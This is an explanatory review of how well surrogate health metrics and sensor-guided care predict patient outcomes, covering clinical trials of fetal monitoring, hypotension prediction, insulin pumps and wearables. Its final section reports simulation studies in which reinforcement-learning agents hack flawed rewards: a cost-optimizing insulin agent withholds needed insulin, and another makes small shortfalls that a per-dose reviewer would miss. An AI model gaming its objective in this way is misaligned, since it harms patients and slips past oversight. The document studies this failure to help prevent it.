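The choice of drug also matters. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, a trial of 7,020 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, empagliflozin lowered A1C by less than half a percentage point compared with placebo. Yet 3.7% of the patients taking it died of cardiovascular causes, versus 5.9% of those on placebo. The drug probably protects the heart and kidneys mainly by means other than lowering blood sugar. An agent that ranked drugs by their effect on A1C would place empagliflozin well below insulin.

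### Why people who respond to treatment do better

In both CANPAP and ACCORD, the patients whose numbers reached a good level did well. A company could easily make the same comparison with its own records and announce that users whose scores improved had fewer hospital stays, but this could be true even if the treatment did nothing.

Suppose 1,000 people use a treatment that has no effect on survival. Six hundred are fairly healthy, with a 5% risk of death, and 400 are frail, with a 20% risk. The treatment improves the reading of 80% of the healthy people but only 30% of the frail ones, perhaps because frail people find it harder to follow. The death rate is 8% among the 600 people whose readings improve and 15.5% among the other 400. Overall, 110 people die, the same number as without the treatment.

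CAST avoided this problem by first identifying the responders and then randomly choosing which of them would keep taking the drug. A company could copy this design by finding users whose readings improve on a treatment and randomly assigning half of them to stop.

### One heart-rate drug in three groups of patients

Ivabradine slows the heart by acting on its natural pacemaker and has little effect on blood pressure. Trials of the drug in three groups of patients come close to testing heart rate itself as a target.

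| Trial | Patients | Fall in heart rate compared with placebo | Result with ivabradine and with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT (2010) | 6,505 with heart failure | About 11 beats a minute after a month | Cardiovascular death or hospital stay for heart failure: 24% and 29% |
| SIGNIFY (2014) | 19,102 with stable coronary disease but no heart failure | About 10 beats a minute after three months | Cardiovascular death or heart attack: 6.8% and 6.4% |
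| RECOVER-AUTONOMIC (2026) | 181 with a heart-rate disorder after COVID | 2.6 beats a minute, in the rise on standing | Symptom score: 1.4 points and 1.1 points lower |

Patients in SHIFT and SIGNIFY had resting heart rates of at least 70, and ivabradine lowered them by about the same amount in both trials, so an agent rewarded for a lower resting heart rate would have given the drug to both groups. In SHIFT, whose patients had heart failure, it clearly helped (hazard ratio 0.82, interval 0.75 to 0.90), mostly by preventing hospital stays. A weakened heart that beats fast has little time to fill between beats, so slowing it may relieve the problem directly. In SIGNIFY, whose patients had coronary disease, the hazard ratio was 1.08 (0.96 to 1.20), and patients whose chest pain limited their activity did worse on the drug (7.6% against 6.5%). A fast heart rate in these patients may be mainly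 a sign of poor health. SIGNIFY also used higher doses, and ivabradine raised the share of patients who developed atrial fibrillation from 3.8% to 5.3%.

The RECOVER-AUTONOMIC trial tested ivabradine in people with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a condition in which the heart races on standing and patients feel dizzy, faint or exhausted. RECOVER (2026), a US government-funded research program on long COVID, reported that the drug lowered heart rate but did not significantly improve symptoms.

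The difference in heart rate was small, however. Pharmacy Times' *Heart Rate vs Quality of Life* (2026) reports that the rise in heart rate on standing shrank by 13.6 beats a minute with ivabradine and by 11.0 with placebo. Patients needed a large rise to be diagnosed, and unusually high readings tend to be lower the next time. An agent that gave these patients a placebo and compared their readings before and after would have reported about four fifths of the drop seen with ivabradine.

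A difference of 2.6 beats per minute is a weak test of whether slowing the heart helps. In RECOVER's *Audio Transcript from July 14, 2026 R3 Seminar* (2026), the lead investigator, Pam Taub, says patients took about half the dose used in her earlier trial. She also questions whether the symptom questionnaire suited such a varied illness. The Hospitalist reports that in the earlier trial, of 22 people with one type of POTS, standing heart rate averaged 78 on ivabradine and 94 on placebo, and symptoms improved. *Ivabradine, Propranolol, and Placebo for Postural Orthostatic Tachycardia Syndrome (POTS)* (2026) also found that ivabradine and the beta blocker propranolol each reduced heart rate and symptoms.

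The RECOVER researchers also randomly assigned patients to usual care, a handout of lifestyle advice, or to coordinated care, which included weekly calls and equipment such as compression stockings. Patients on ivabradine reported more improvement with coordinated care than with the handout. The care alone could have caused this, but a statistical test suggested that the drug's effect differed between the two kinds of care (P = 0.004). Since the drug made almost no difference overall, it may have done slightly worse than placebo in patients who got only the handout. Each of the four combinations of treatment and care had only about 45 patients, so this finding needs to be tested in a larger trial.

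### Blood pressure, the best-tested target

Blood pressure has the best record of these numbers. SPRINT enrolled 9,361 Americans aged 50 or over with raised cardiovascular risk but no diabetes or earlier stroke. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two figures) below 120 in half and below 140 in the others. After a year the averages were 121 and 136. The trial's sponsor ended the treatment early, after about three years, because the lower target had cut the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths by 25% (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.64 to 0.89). There were 155 deaths from any cause in the intensive group and 210 in the other.

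The lower target also caused harm that a blood pressure reading would not show. Serious kidney injury affected 4.1% of the intensive group and 2.5% of the others, and more people in the intensive group fainted.

The ACCORD blood pressure trial tested the same two targets in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes and found no clear benefit for the combined cardiovascular outcome (hazard ratio 0.88, interval 0.73 to 1.06). The trial was probably too small to detect a benefit, so it doesn't show that blood pressure is a valid target only in people without diabetes. Its interval includes SPRINT's result, and in 2024 BPROAD, a Chinese trial of 12,821 people with diabetes, found a 21% reduction in cardiovascular events.

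Blood pressure is a good surrogate partly because trials of many different treatments support it. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad et al., 2016) pooled 123 trials and found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut strokes by about 27%. The choice of drug still matters. In the LIFE trial of 9,193 patients, losartan and atenolol lowered blood pressure almost equally, but patients taking losartan had 25% fewer strokes.

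SPRINT's method of measuring blood pressure also limits how its results apply to watch readings. Staff used an automatic cuff after five minutes of rest and averaged three readings. A watch that estimates blood pressure from the pulse may give a different number for the same person, so an agent that applies SPRINT's target to the watch's number could overtreat that person.

### How often surrogates predict patient outcomes

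CAST and SPRINT are famous partly because their results were striking, so they can't show how often surrogates fail. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) examined that question for cancer. It collected analyses that had compared many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, also had larger effects on survival. Of 65 correlations, 34 were weak (0.7 or less), 16 were moderate and 15 were strong (0.85 or more). At a correlation of 0.7, the effect on the surrogate accounts for about half of the variation in the effect on survival.

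For other chronic diseases, the evidence is often missing. In *Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Wallach, Yoon and colleagues looked at 37 surrogates that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as grounds for approving a drug. For 22 of them, they found no pooled analysis of trials that compared effects on the surrogate with effects on patients.

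About a quarter of the cancer surrogates were therefore good guides to survival. Nobody has made a similar estimate for wearable metrics, but the share may well be lower, since researchers usually choose a surrogate for drug trials because they already have some reason to trust it.

### Metrics that wearables report

Shaywitz (2025), in *Seeking Pockets of Reducibility in Personalized Medicine*, wrote that the link between metrics derived from wearables and later health "remains unproven". Some of the underlying quantities predict health when a laboratory measures them, but there is much less evidence that changing them improves health.

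| Metric | Closest evidence from trials | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Small, short trials of breathing exercises | Less self-reported stress; no evidence on illness or death |
| Sleep stages | ADVENT-HF, with laboratory recordings | Slightly better quality of life; no clear effect on deaths |
| Estimated fitness | Trials of exercise programs | Longer survival after colon cancer; no clear effect in a general older population |
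| Glucose variability without diabetes | Acarbose in people with heart disease and mildly raised blood sugar | Fewer cases of diabetes; no fewer cardiovascular events |

Low heart rate variability predicts death after a heart attack. But almost anyone can raise it within minutes by breathing slowly, so a higher reading is weak evidence about the state of the heart. No large trial has tested whether raising heart rate variability prevents disease.

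In ADVENT-HF, the ventilator reduced light sleep and increased deep and REM sleep. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and their quality of life improved by 2.8 points on a 105-point questionnaire, less than the change of about 5 points that doctors usually consider noticeable. The ventilator also stopped the breathing pauses and reduced awakenings, so the change in sleep stages may not have caused even this small benefit. The laboratory identified sleep stages from brain waves, while a watch infers them from movement and pulse. Shaywitz describes a Google model that used several weeks of Fitbit data to predict how well people said they slept. It did about as well as a simple statistical formula, and neither was very accurate.

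The case for trying to improve a measured number is strongest for fitness. CHALLENGE assigned 889 people who had finished treatment for colon cancer to either a three-year exercise program or written health advice. After eight years, 90% of the exercise group were alive, compared with 83% of the advice group. Generation 100, in Norway, offered people in their seventies five years of supervised training. Death rates were similar in the training groups (4.5%) and the control group (4.7%), which was also fairly active. CHALLENGE supports exercise, but it doesn't show that raising a watch's fitness score prolongs life, since a drug that slows the heart could also raise that score.

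Companies now sell glucose sensors to people without diabetes, often with advice on avoiding glucose spikes after meals. No trial has tested whether flatter glucose curves prevent illness in healthy people. In the ACE trial, 6,522 Chinese patients with coronary disease and mildly raised blood sugar took either a placebo or acarbose, which reduces spikes after meals. Acarbose lowered the rate of new diabetes by 18% but did not reduce the rate of cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.11).

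Trials in healthy people are very hard to run, so these metrics may be useful despite the lack of evidence. Suppose 2% of a company's users would die within ten years, and improving some metric would reduce that to 1.8%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need to follow about 73,000 people in each group for ten years to show the difference. A trial of whether users feel more rested or miss fewer days of work would need far fewer people and could finish within months.

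## Trials in which software or sensor readings directed care

In most of the treatment trials, doctors chose a drug or a target at the start and kept to it. A health agent would instead keep changing a patient's care as new readings came in. Researchers have tested this approach in labour wards, operating theatres and patients' homes.

### Continuous fetal monitoring in childbirth

Contractions reduce the oxygen that reaches a baby, and a baby who runs short develops an abnormal heart rate. A midwife can listen to the heartbeat at intervals, typically every 15 to 30 minutes in active labour, or a machine can record it continuously. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* reports that hospitals widely adopted continuous monitoring in the 1970s. In the 1980s, doctors learned that the tracings predicted a newborn's condition poorly. The largest trial of continuous monitoring,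 in Dublin, found no reduction in deaths or cerebral palsy.

*Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (Ostrem‐Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low, 2026) reports the combined results of 13 trials with more than 37,000 women.

| Outcome | Relative risk with continuous monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |
| Delivery with forceps or suction | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 |
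| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Death of the baby | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |

At a hospital without continuous monitoring, 100 of every 1,000 women might have a caesarean and 3 of every 1,000 babies might have a seizure. If these ratios held there, continuous monitoring would lead to 63 more caesareans and 1.5 fewer babies with seizures per 1,000 births, or about 42 extra caesareans for each baby spared a seizure.

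Many parents would accept those odds if preventing a seizure also prevented brain damage. But researchers followed up the babies who had had seizures and found equal numbers with cerebral palsy in the two groups at age four. Monitoring apparently prevented only seizures that weren't associated with lasting damage.

Monitoring may still save a few lives. *A study of an intelligent system* cites an analysis that counted only deaths from lack of oxygen during labour. The analysis found 58% lower odds of such deaths with monitoring, though the interval around that estimate ran from 2% to 83%.

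In several trials, low-risk women had a 20-minute recording of the fetal heart rate when they arrived at the hospital. They were 30% more likely to go on to continuous monitoring than women who had no such recording, and possibly more likely to have a caesarean (relative risk 1.20, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.44), but their babies did no better.

### Software that interpreted the tracings

These results may have occurred because staff misread the tracings, in which case software might help. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested this in 46,042 women in the UK and Ireland, all of whom had continuous monitoring. For half of them, software analysed the tracing and displayed a blue, yellow or red alert, depending on how abnormal it was. Staff decided how to respond.

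The babies' outcomes were about the same with and without the software. In each group, 0.7% died or had a serious problem linked to lack of oxygen (172 babies with the software and 171 without; relative risk 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25). The children's development at age two did not differ either. Staff took blood samples from slightly more babies during labour when they had the software (10.3% against 9.5%), so they did respond to the alerts to some extent.

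Many of the alerts were wrong. An expert reviewed 473 tracings with a red alert and found a valid concern in 58%. In another 27%, the software had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. About 11% of women had a red alert, so even if every baby with a poor outcome had triggered one, only about 7% of women with an alert would have had such a baby.

More accurate alerts might not have helped either. A panel reviewed 71 of the worst cases and judged that better care might have changed the outcome in 38% of them, with little difference between the groups. Most of the failures in care seemed to occur after staff had recognized the abnormal heart rate and had to decide how to respond.

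*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* objects that the same staff cared for both groups, so they may have learned from the software and become better at reading tracings without it. Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen this, but they expected the software to still help staff who were naturally poor at recognizing patterns, because training would not improve them. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* suggests instead that INFANT and the two other systems tested in randomized trials had little to add because they mostly looked for the same features as human staff.

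### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Patients whose blood pressure drops during surgery are more likely to have kidney or heart damage afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index, an algorithm sold by Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and displays a number from 0 to 100. A high number indicates that mean arterial pressure is likely to fall below 65 mmHg within minutes.

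*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) identified a flaw in how the index's developers selected their data. For examples of patients about to have low pressure, the developers used readings taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before a fall below 65. For examples of stable patients, they used the midpoints of half-hour periods in which the pressure stayed above 75. They therefore left out any patient whose pressure stayed at 72 for an hour and never fell further. Every reading below 75 in the data came from someone about to have low pressure, so the algorithm could learn to treat any such reading as a warning.

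The algorithm is secret, so Enevoldsen and Vistisen had to argue from the published methods and a simulation. Later measurements support their argument. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the index and the patient's current pressure in a study of 100 patients. The index reaches its alarm level of 85 when the pressure falls to about 72 mmHg. An earlier study found that the index predicted low pressure better than the current pressure did, but several recent studies found no difference. Michard and colleagues suggest that a simple alarm set at 72 mmHg might work as well and cost less.

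False alerts from the index are hard to count because, if an anaesthetist responds to an alert with a drug and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the alert may have been false or the drug may have worked. Any health agent that acts on its own forecasts will have this problem. One study avoided it by hiding the index from the anaesthetists, and 62% of the alerts proved correct. Michard and colleagues estimate that between one third and two thirds of alerts are false.

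Using the index reduces low blood pressure. Felippe, Pinho and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, combined 11 trials with 789 patients and found that using the index shortened the time below 65 mmHg by about 16 minutes per patient. It did not significantly reduce kidney injury (relative risk 0.81, interval 0.48 to 1.36) or shorten hospital stays. In a trial of 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that the group treated according to the index had less low pressure but more high pressure, a sign that some patients got too much treatment. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial in lung surgery in which the index again reduced low pressure. Kidney injury affected 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it, too few cases to show a difference.

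The largest trial of the index, reported in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Of the patients treated according to the index, 89% received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 77% of the others. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the others (relative risk 0.89, interval 0.54 to 1.49), and complications of any kind in 31.9% and 29.7%, respectively. The researchers did not record how long each patient's pressure was low, so it is unclear whether the index failed to prevent low pressure or preventing it did not help.

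The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers had hoped to cut the rate of kidney injury from 10% to 5%. Confirming a fall from 7.0% to 6.1% would take about 12,000 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards.

Another trial tested whether individual blood pressure targets helped patients. Before surgery, doctors estimated each patient's risk of low blood pressure and set a minimum of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg accordingly. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that the investigators planned to enrol 5,000 patients but stopped early because a benefit had become very unlikely. Average disability scores six months after surgery were 17.7 with the individual minimums and 18.2 with routine care, and none of the 23 other outcomes differed significantly.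 However, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite an earlier trial, INPRESS, in which individual targets reduced organ damage. Preventing low blood pressure may therefore help some patients, but 16 fewer minutes of it is not evidence of fewer complications.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Too much can cause a seizure or even death within hours. Control-IQ, an automated system made by Tandem Diabetes Care, adjusts the dose as follows:

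1. A CGM sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes.
2. The software forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, taking account of recent readings and the insulin still active in the body.
3. If the forecast is above 160 mg/dL, the pump increases its steady background flow of insulin. If the forecast is above 180, the pump can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour.
4. The software limits the extra dose to 60% of the calculated amount. Suppose the forecast is 195 and one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50. Reaching the system's target of 110 would take 1.7 units, so the pump gives 1.0.
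5. If the forecast drops below about 112, the pump reduces the background flow. If it drops below 70, the pump stops the flow altogether.

The user still has to tell the pump about meals, because most meals raise glucose faster than the insulin can lower it.

The limit on the extra dose matters because nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. Suspending the flow only stops further delivery, and the last dose keeps working for several hours. Even so, in the 2013 ASPIRE In-Home trial of 247 people, pumps that stopped when glucose fell too low reduced a combined measure of the depth and duration of low glucose at night by about 38%, without raising A1C.

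The main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, followed 168 people aged 14 to 71 for six months. Two thirds used Control-IQ, and the rest used a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and was 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell, by about 13 minutes a day. An agent rewarded only for lowering average glucose could easily have made low glucose more common, as intensive treatment did in the DCCT.

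The trial mainly measured blood sugar rather than its effects on health. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and six months is far too short to observe damage to the eyes or kidneys. The strongest reason to expect Control-IQ to reduce that damage is the DCCT, in which lowering A1C by two percentage points prevented much of it. Control-IQ lowered A1C by a third of a percentage point compared with the other group, so it probably has a long-term benefit, but a smaller one.

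In 2025, Beate Karges and colleagues compared the records of nearly 14,000 young people with type 1 diabetes in Germany and neighbouring countries, about half of whom used automated systems. These users had fewer comas from low blood sugar (0.6 against 0.9 per 100 patient-years) but more ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin (1.7 against 1.0). The trial was too small to measure either difference. Karges and colleagues did not assign the treatments at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of their results. But a blocked tube can also cause ketoacidosis by stopping insulin from reaching the patient, even when the software chooses the right dose.

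### AI coaching for diabetes

In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large US trial reported in 2002, a lifestyle program with human coaches reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% among people at high risk. In a trial reported in 2025, Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the coaching. They assigned 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to a human-led program or to an app with a connected scale. The app used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback on its own choices, to personalize messages about food, weight and exercise.

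After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group met the trial's definition of success. The AI program was unlikely to be more than about 8 percentage points worse, within the 15 points the researchers had decided to accept. More people started the AI program (93% against 83%) and more finished it (64% against 50%), which would matter in places with too few coaches.

The trial defined success only by A1C, weight and exercise. Participants had to keep their A1C below the threshold for diabetes and also do one of the following: lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise for at least 150 minutes a week, or lower their A1C by 0.2 percentage points. Two A1C tests of the same person can easily differ by 0.2 points, so some successes may have been due to chance. The weight targets have better support, because weight loss was a central part of the program that prevented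 diabetes in the earlier trial. The trial had no untreated group, so it could not establish how much either program helped.

The results of a trial by Twin Health, a US company, look far more impressive. The company's program for people with type 2 diabetes combines data from a glucose sensor, an activity tracker, a scale and a blood pressure cuff. AI software uses the data to recommend meals, exercise and sleep habits, with support from human staff. The trial, also reported in 2025, assigned 150 patients to the program or to usual care. After a year, 71% of the program group had an A1C below 6.5% while taking no diabetes drug except metformin, compared with about 2% of the usual-care group. The program group lost 8.6% of their weight, against 4.6% for usual care.

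Much of the contrast could come from how the trial defined success. A patient with an A1C of 6.3% who still took a second drug would have counted as a failure. Reducing medication was one of the program's aims, while doctors providing usual care had less reason to stop drugs that were working.

Stopping drugs could also do harm that A1C does not show. In the program group, the share of patients taking GLP-1 drugs fell from 41% to 6%, and the share taking SGLT2 inhibitors fell from 27% to 1%. The SGLT2 inhibitor empagliflozin prevented cardiovascular deaths in EMPA-REG OUTCOME, and some GLP-1 drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes. Weight loss may make up for losing these benefits in some patients, but the trial was too small and short to measure an effect on heart attacks. An agent rewarded for good A1C with fewer drugs would have no incentive to keep a drug that protects the heart in ways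 A1C does not reflect.

### Heart failure and pressure in the lungs

In heart failure, fluid builds up and pressure rises in the arteries of the lungs, often weeks before the patient feels breathless. CardioMEMS is a small sensor that doctors implant in one of these arteries. The patient takes a reading each day, and a doctor or nurse who sees the pressure rising can increase the dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid through the kidneys.

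The CHAMPION trial implanted the sensor in 550 patients but gave doctors the readings for only about half of them. In the first six months, the 270 patients whose doctors used the readings had 84 hospital stays for heart failure, compared with 120 among the other 280, a rate about 28% lower. Hospital stays are a patient outcome, but not a perfectly objective one, because doctors who knew the readings also helped decide whom to admit. Nurses employed by the manufacturer also sent doctors treatment suggestions for the 270 patients, so this advice may have caused part of the benefit.

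Later trials gave mixed but mostly favourable results. In GUIDE-HF, with 1,000 patients, monitoring did not clearly reduce the combined rate of deaths, hospital stays and urgent visits (hazard ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.05), although the pandemic disrupted care partway through. In MONITOR-HF, a Dutch trial of 348 patients, monitoring reduced hospital stays for heart failure by 44% and improved quality of life. Its patients knew whether they had a sensor, which could have influenced their quality-of-life ratings.

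An earlier trial, DOT-HF, shows that the choice of sensor and response matters. Its 335 patients had implanted heart devices that could estimate fluid in the chest from its electrical resistance. For half the patients, the device sounded an alarm when the estimate suggested that fluid was building up, and doctors could see the readings. These patients made about three times as many outpatient visits as the others (250 against 84) and had more hospital stays for heart failure (hazard ratio 1.79, interval 1.08 to 2.95), and no fewer of them died. The alarm may have sent people to hospital who could have stayed at home.

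### An app and a watch for atrial fibrillation

mAFA-II tested an app in 3,324 Chinese patients who already had AF. It helped doctors estimate each patient's risks of stroke and bleeding, choose treatment, and manage symptoms and other conditions such as high blood pressure. Strokes, other clots, deaths or repeat hospital stays affected 1.9% of the app group and 6.0% of the usual-care group (hazard ratio 0.39, interval 0.22 to 0.67).

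These are patient outcomes, but the effect seems too large for the app alone to have caused it. Most of the difference came from repeat hospital stays (1.2% against 4.5%), which depend partly on doctors' decisions. The researchers also assigned patients in whole groups rather than individually, and the app group was three years younger on average. Even if the benefit is real, it is weak evidence about acting on sensor readings, because the app mainly helped doctors follow a treatment plan.

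REACT-AF is a more direct test of whether a watch can guide treatment. HospiMedica's *Wearables Could Reduce Need for Continuous Blood Thinners* (2025) describes it as a seven-year trial at more than 80 US sites. The trial compares continuous use of blood thinners with 30-day courses that start when an Apple Watch detects an AF episode lasting at least an hour. Patients in the watch-guided group who have no such episodes take no blood thinner, so they avoid its bleeding risk.

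Rod Passman, who leads REACT-AF, told HospiMedica that the risk of stroke is highest in the weeks after an episode and then returns to a low level. The ASSERT results make this less certain, because few of the patients who had a stroke had been in AF shortly before. If the same were true in REACT-AF, most strokes would occur while patients were off the drug. But some of those strokes may be of kinds that a blood thinner would not prevent, so taking it all year would not help much either. The trial should settle this, because it counts strokes, deaths and major bleeding as well as days on the drug.

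A missed episode in the screening trials usually left a patient's care unchanged, but in REACT-AF it could leave someone without the protection of a blood thinner they would otherwise have taken every day. An agent rewarded for reducing drug use could raise its score by missing episodes.

### What the successful programs have in common

Automated insulin delivery and lung-pressure monitoring have the best results among these programs. They differ from fetal monitoring and the Hypotension Prediction Index in several ways.

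| Program | Evidence for the target | Does treatment act on the cause? | Protection against overshooting | When harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal monitoring | Weak | Yes, if the baby really lacks oxygen | Little, and nobody can undo a caesarean | Hours to days |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | Mixed | Sometimes | No penalty for high pressure | Minutes for high pressure, days for kidney injury |
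| Automated insulin delivery | Strong | Yes, it replaces missing insulin | Reduced doses and automatic suspension | Minutes for low glucose |
| Lung-pressure monitoring | Good for hospital stays | Yes, diuretics remove excess fluid | A lower limit as well as an upper one | Days, through pressure readings and blood tests |

A validated target probably matters most. The DCCT had already shown that lowering glucose protects patients with type 1 diabetes, so engineers could concentrate on lowering it safely. There was less evidence for targeting pulmonary artery pressure when CHAMPION began, and that trial tested the target and the monitoring together.

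The treatment also has to address the reason for the abnormal reading. Blood pressure can fall during surgery because of blood loss, deep anaesthesia or a weak heart. A drug that narrows the blood vessels may raise the reading in all three cases without replacing lost blood or strengthening the heart. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues tested a protocol that used extra measurements to look for the cause, but the trial could not establish whether the anaesthetists followed it.

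Penalizing overshoot protects patients even when the target is sound. An insulin pump that kept dosing until glucose was as low as possible would kill its users. In the CHAMPION trial, doctors had a target range for pulmonary artery pressure, so a low reading was a reason to reduce the diuretic.

Detecting harm quickly helps an agent correct itself, but it isn't sufficient. Labour ward staff know within minutes of birth whether a baby is in trouble, yet they can't tell whether a particular caesarean was necessary. An insulin pump receives a new glucose reading every five minutes and can adjust the same person's dose. REACT-AF has no such feedback, because a stroke may come months after a missed episode of atrial fibrillation.

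## Simulations and benchmarks of AI agents

Researchers can let software optimize a flawed health metric as far as possible in simulated patients, which no ethics committee would allow in real ones. They train an agent on a proxy and then check the simulated patient's health, which the agent was never rewarded for.

### Insulin dosing in a simulator

The best-known experiments of this kind use a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a continuous glucose monitor with realistic measurement errors. Every five minutes, an agent trained by reinforcement learning sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose.

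Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used the simulator to test whether more capable agents exploit a flawed objective more. They used a medical measure of glucose risk as the proxy and treated the patient's expected bill as the true objective. The bill combined insulin at $0.32 a unit with emergency visits for low glucose at $1,350 each. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of low glucose more than smaller ones, but they gave more insulin and cost the patient more overall. At those prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have prevented fewer than one visit for every 4,200 extra units they gave.

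Most doctors would probably still choose the larger network's treatment, but it could be the wrong choice for the patient Pan and colleagues had in mind, who struggles to pay for insulin. The experiment is therefore evidence that an agent neglects what its objective leaves out, but not that lowering glucose risk is bad for health.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies, including some for traffic control and pandemic policy. In five of them, the true score fell as the agents became more capable. The fall was gradual in the glucose simulator but sudden in the other four, where it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true score stayed positively correlated even in the fully trained agents. A company that only checked whether its metric still correlated with health could easily have missed the problem.

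Two years later, *Correlated Proxies* reversed the glucose experiment. The proxy rewarded spending less on insulin, and the true objective was a standard measure of the patient's health risk. The researchers started with an agent that imitated a conventional dosing algorithm and trained it for about 50 million decisions, or roughly 475 years of simulated treatment. The table gives scores on the true objective in thousands, and scores closer to zero are better.

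| Agent | True health score |
|---|---|
| Imitates the conventional algorithm | −72.6 |
| Trained to save money on insulin | −599.0 |
| Same training, with a penalty for straying from the conventional algorithm | −47.6 |
| Trained on health risk directly | −43.4 |

The agent trained to save money left the patient with about eight times the health risk that the conventional algorithm did. The paper gives the proxy scores only in graphs, but these clearly show that the agent reached situations that scored well on cost and very badly on health.

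Cost looked like a reasonable proxy for health before the agent optimized it. Under the conventional algorithm, lower spending went with lower health risk, presumably because that algorithm gives more insulin when glucose is high. The agent was rewarded for spending less, so it unsurprisingly withheld insulin that the patient needed, which harmed the patient.

*Correlated Proxies* also describes an agent that tended to give slightly less insulin than the conventional algorithm. Its individual doses looked almost normal, and a reviewer checking them one at a time would have had little reason to object, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. An agent that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so small shortfalls add up.

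### Later tests in the same simulator

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the simulator to test a way of correcting the cost-based reward. They based the correction on judgments of which of two simulated 20-day treatment records was better. Agents trained on the corrected reward did better than the policy they were compared with. But when the researchers trained agents for longer than they had while correcting the reward, the simulated patients' health eventually got worse again. This did not happen in their traffic and pandemic simulations.

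The judgments came from a formula based on the true health score, with some random error, because hiring enough experts would have cost too much. Real doctors might disagree with one another more, or they might tend to make the same mistakes, which random error does not reproduce.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents to do as well as possible under the worst objective compatible with the proxy. They also used software to look for situations that the conventional policy had never encountered. It found none in the glucose simulator, but they suspect it may have missed rare events. The simulator offers several other measures of patient health, which Liu and colleagues left out because choosing a sensible combination would have required knowing what doctors want. A company designing a readiness score also has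 to choose which health measures to combine and how.

These experiments are strong evidence that a bad objective can cause harm, because the researchers changed the objective while keeping the patient and the task the same. They can't show how often this would happen in real patients. The researchers chose proxies that were likely to fail, and the eightfold increase in risk depends on the proxy, the length of training and the equations that simulate the body. Real patients also notice when they feel thirsty or ill, check their glucose and call a doctor. Commercial insulin pumps mostly follow fixed rules, so they have no reward to exploit.

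### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Hospital records describe real patients, but only under the treatments their doctors chose. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from such records was for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs can fail. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), but they disagree about the doses.

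In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, software that learned from about 17,000 intensive care admissions. For every four hours of a patient's stay, it assigned the patient to one of 750 groups with similar readings and chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

This reward was a patient outcome, so the agent could not raise its score by improving a laboratory value. But a single result arrives after many decisions, and the software has to determine which of them mattered. In 2017, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues had tried adding smaller rewards during treatment for improvements in blood lactate and in a score of organ failure. Such rewards make learning easier, but they again allow the agent to raise its score by improving a proxy.

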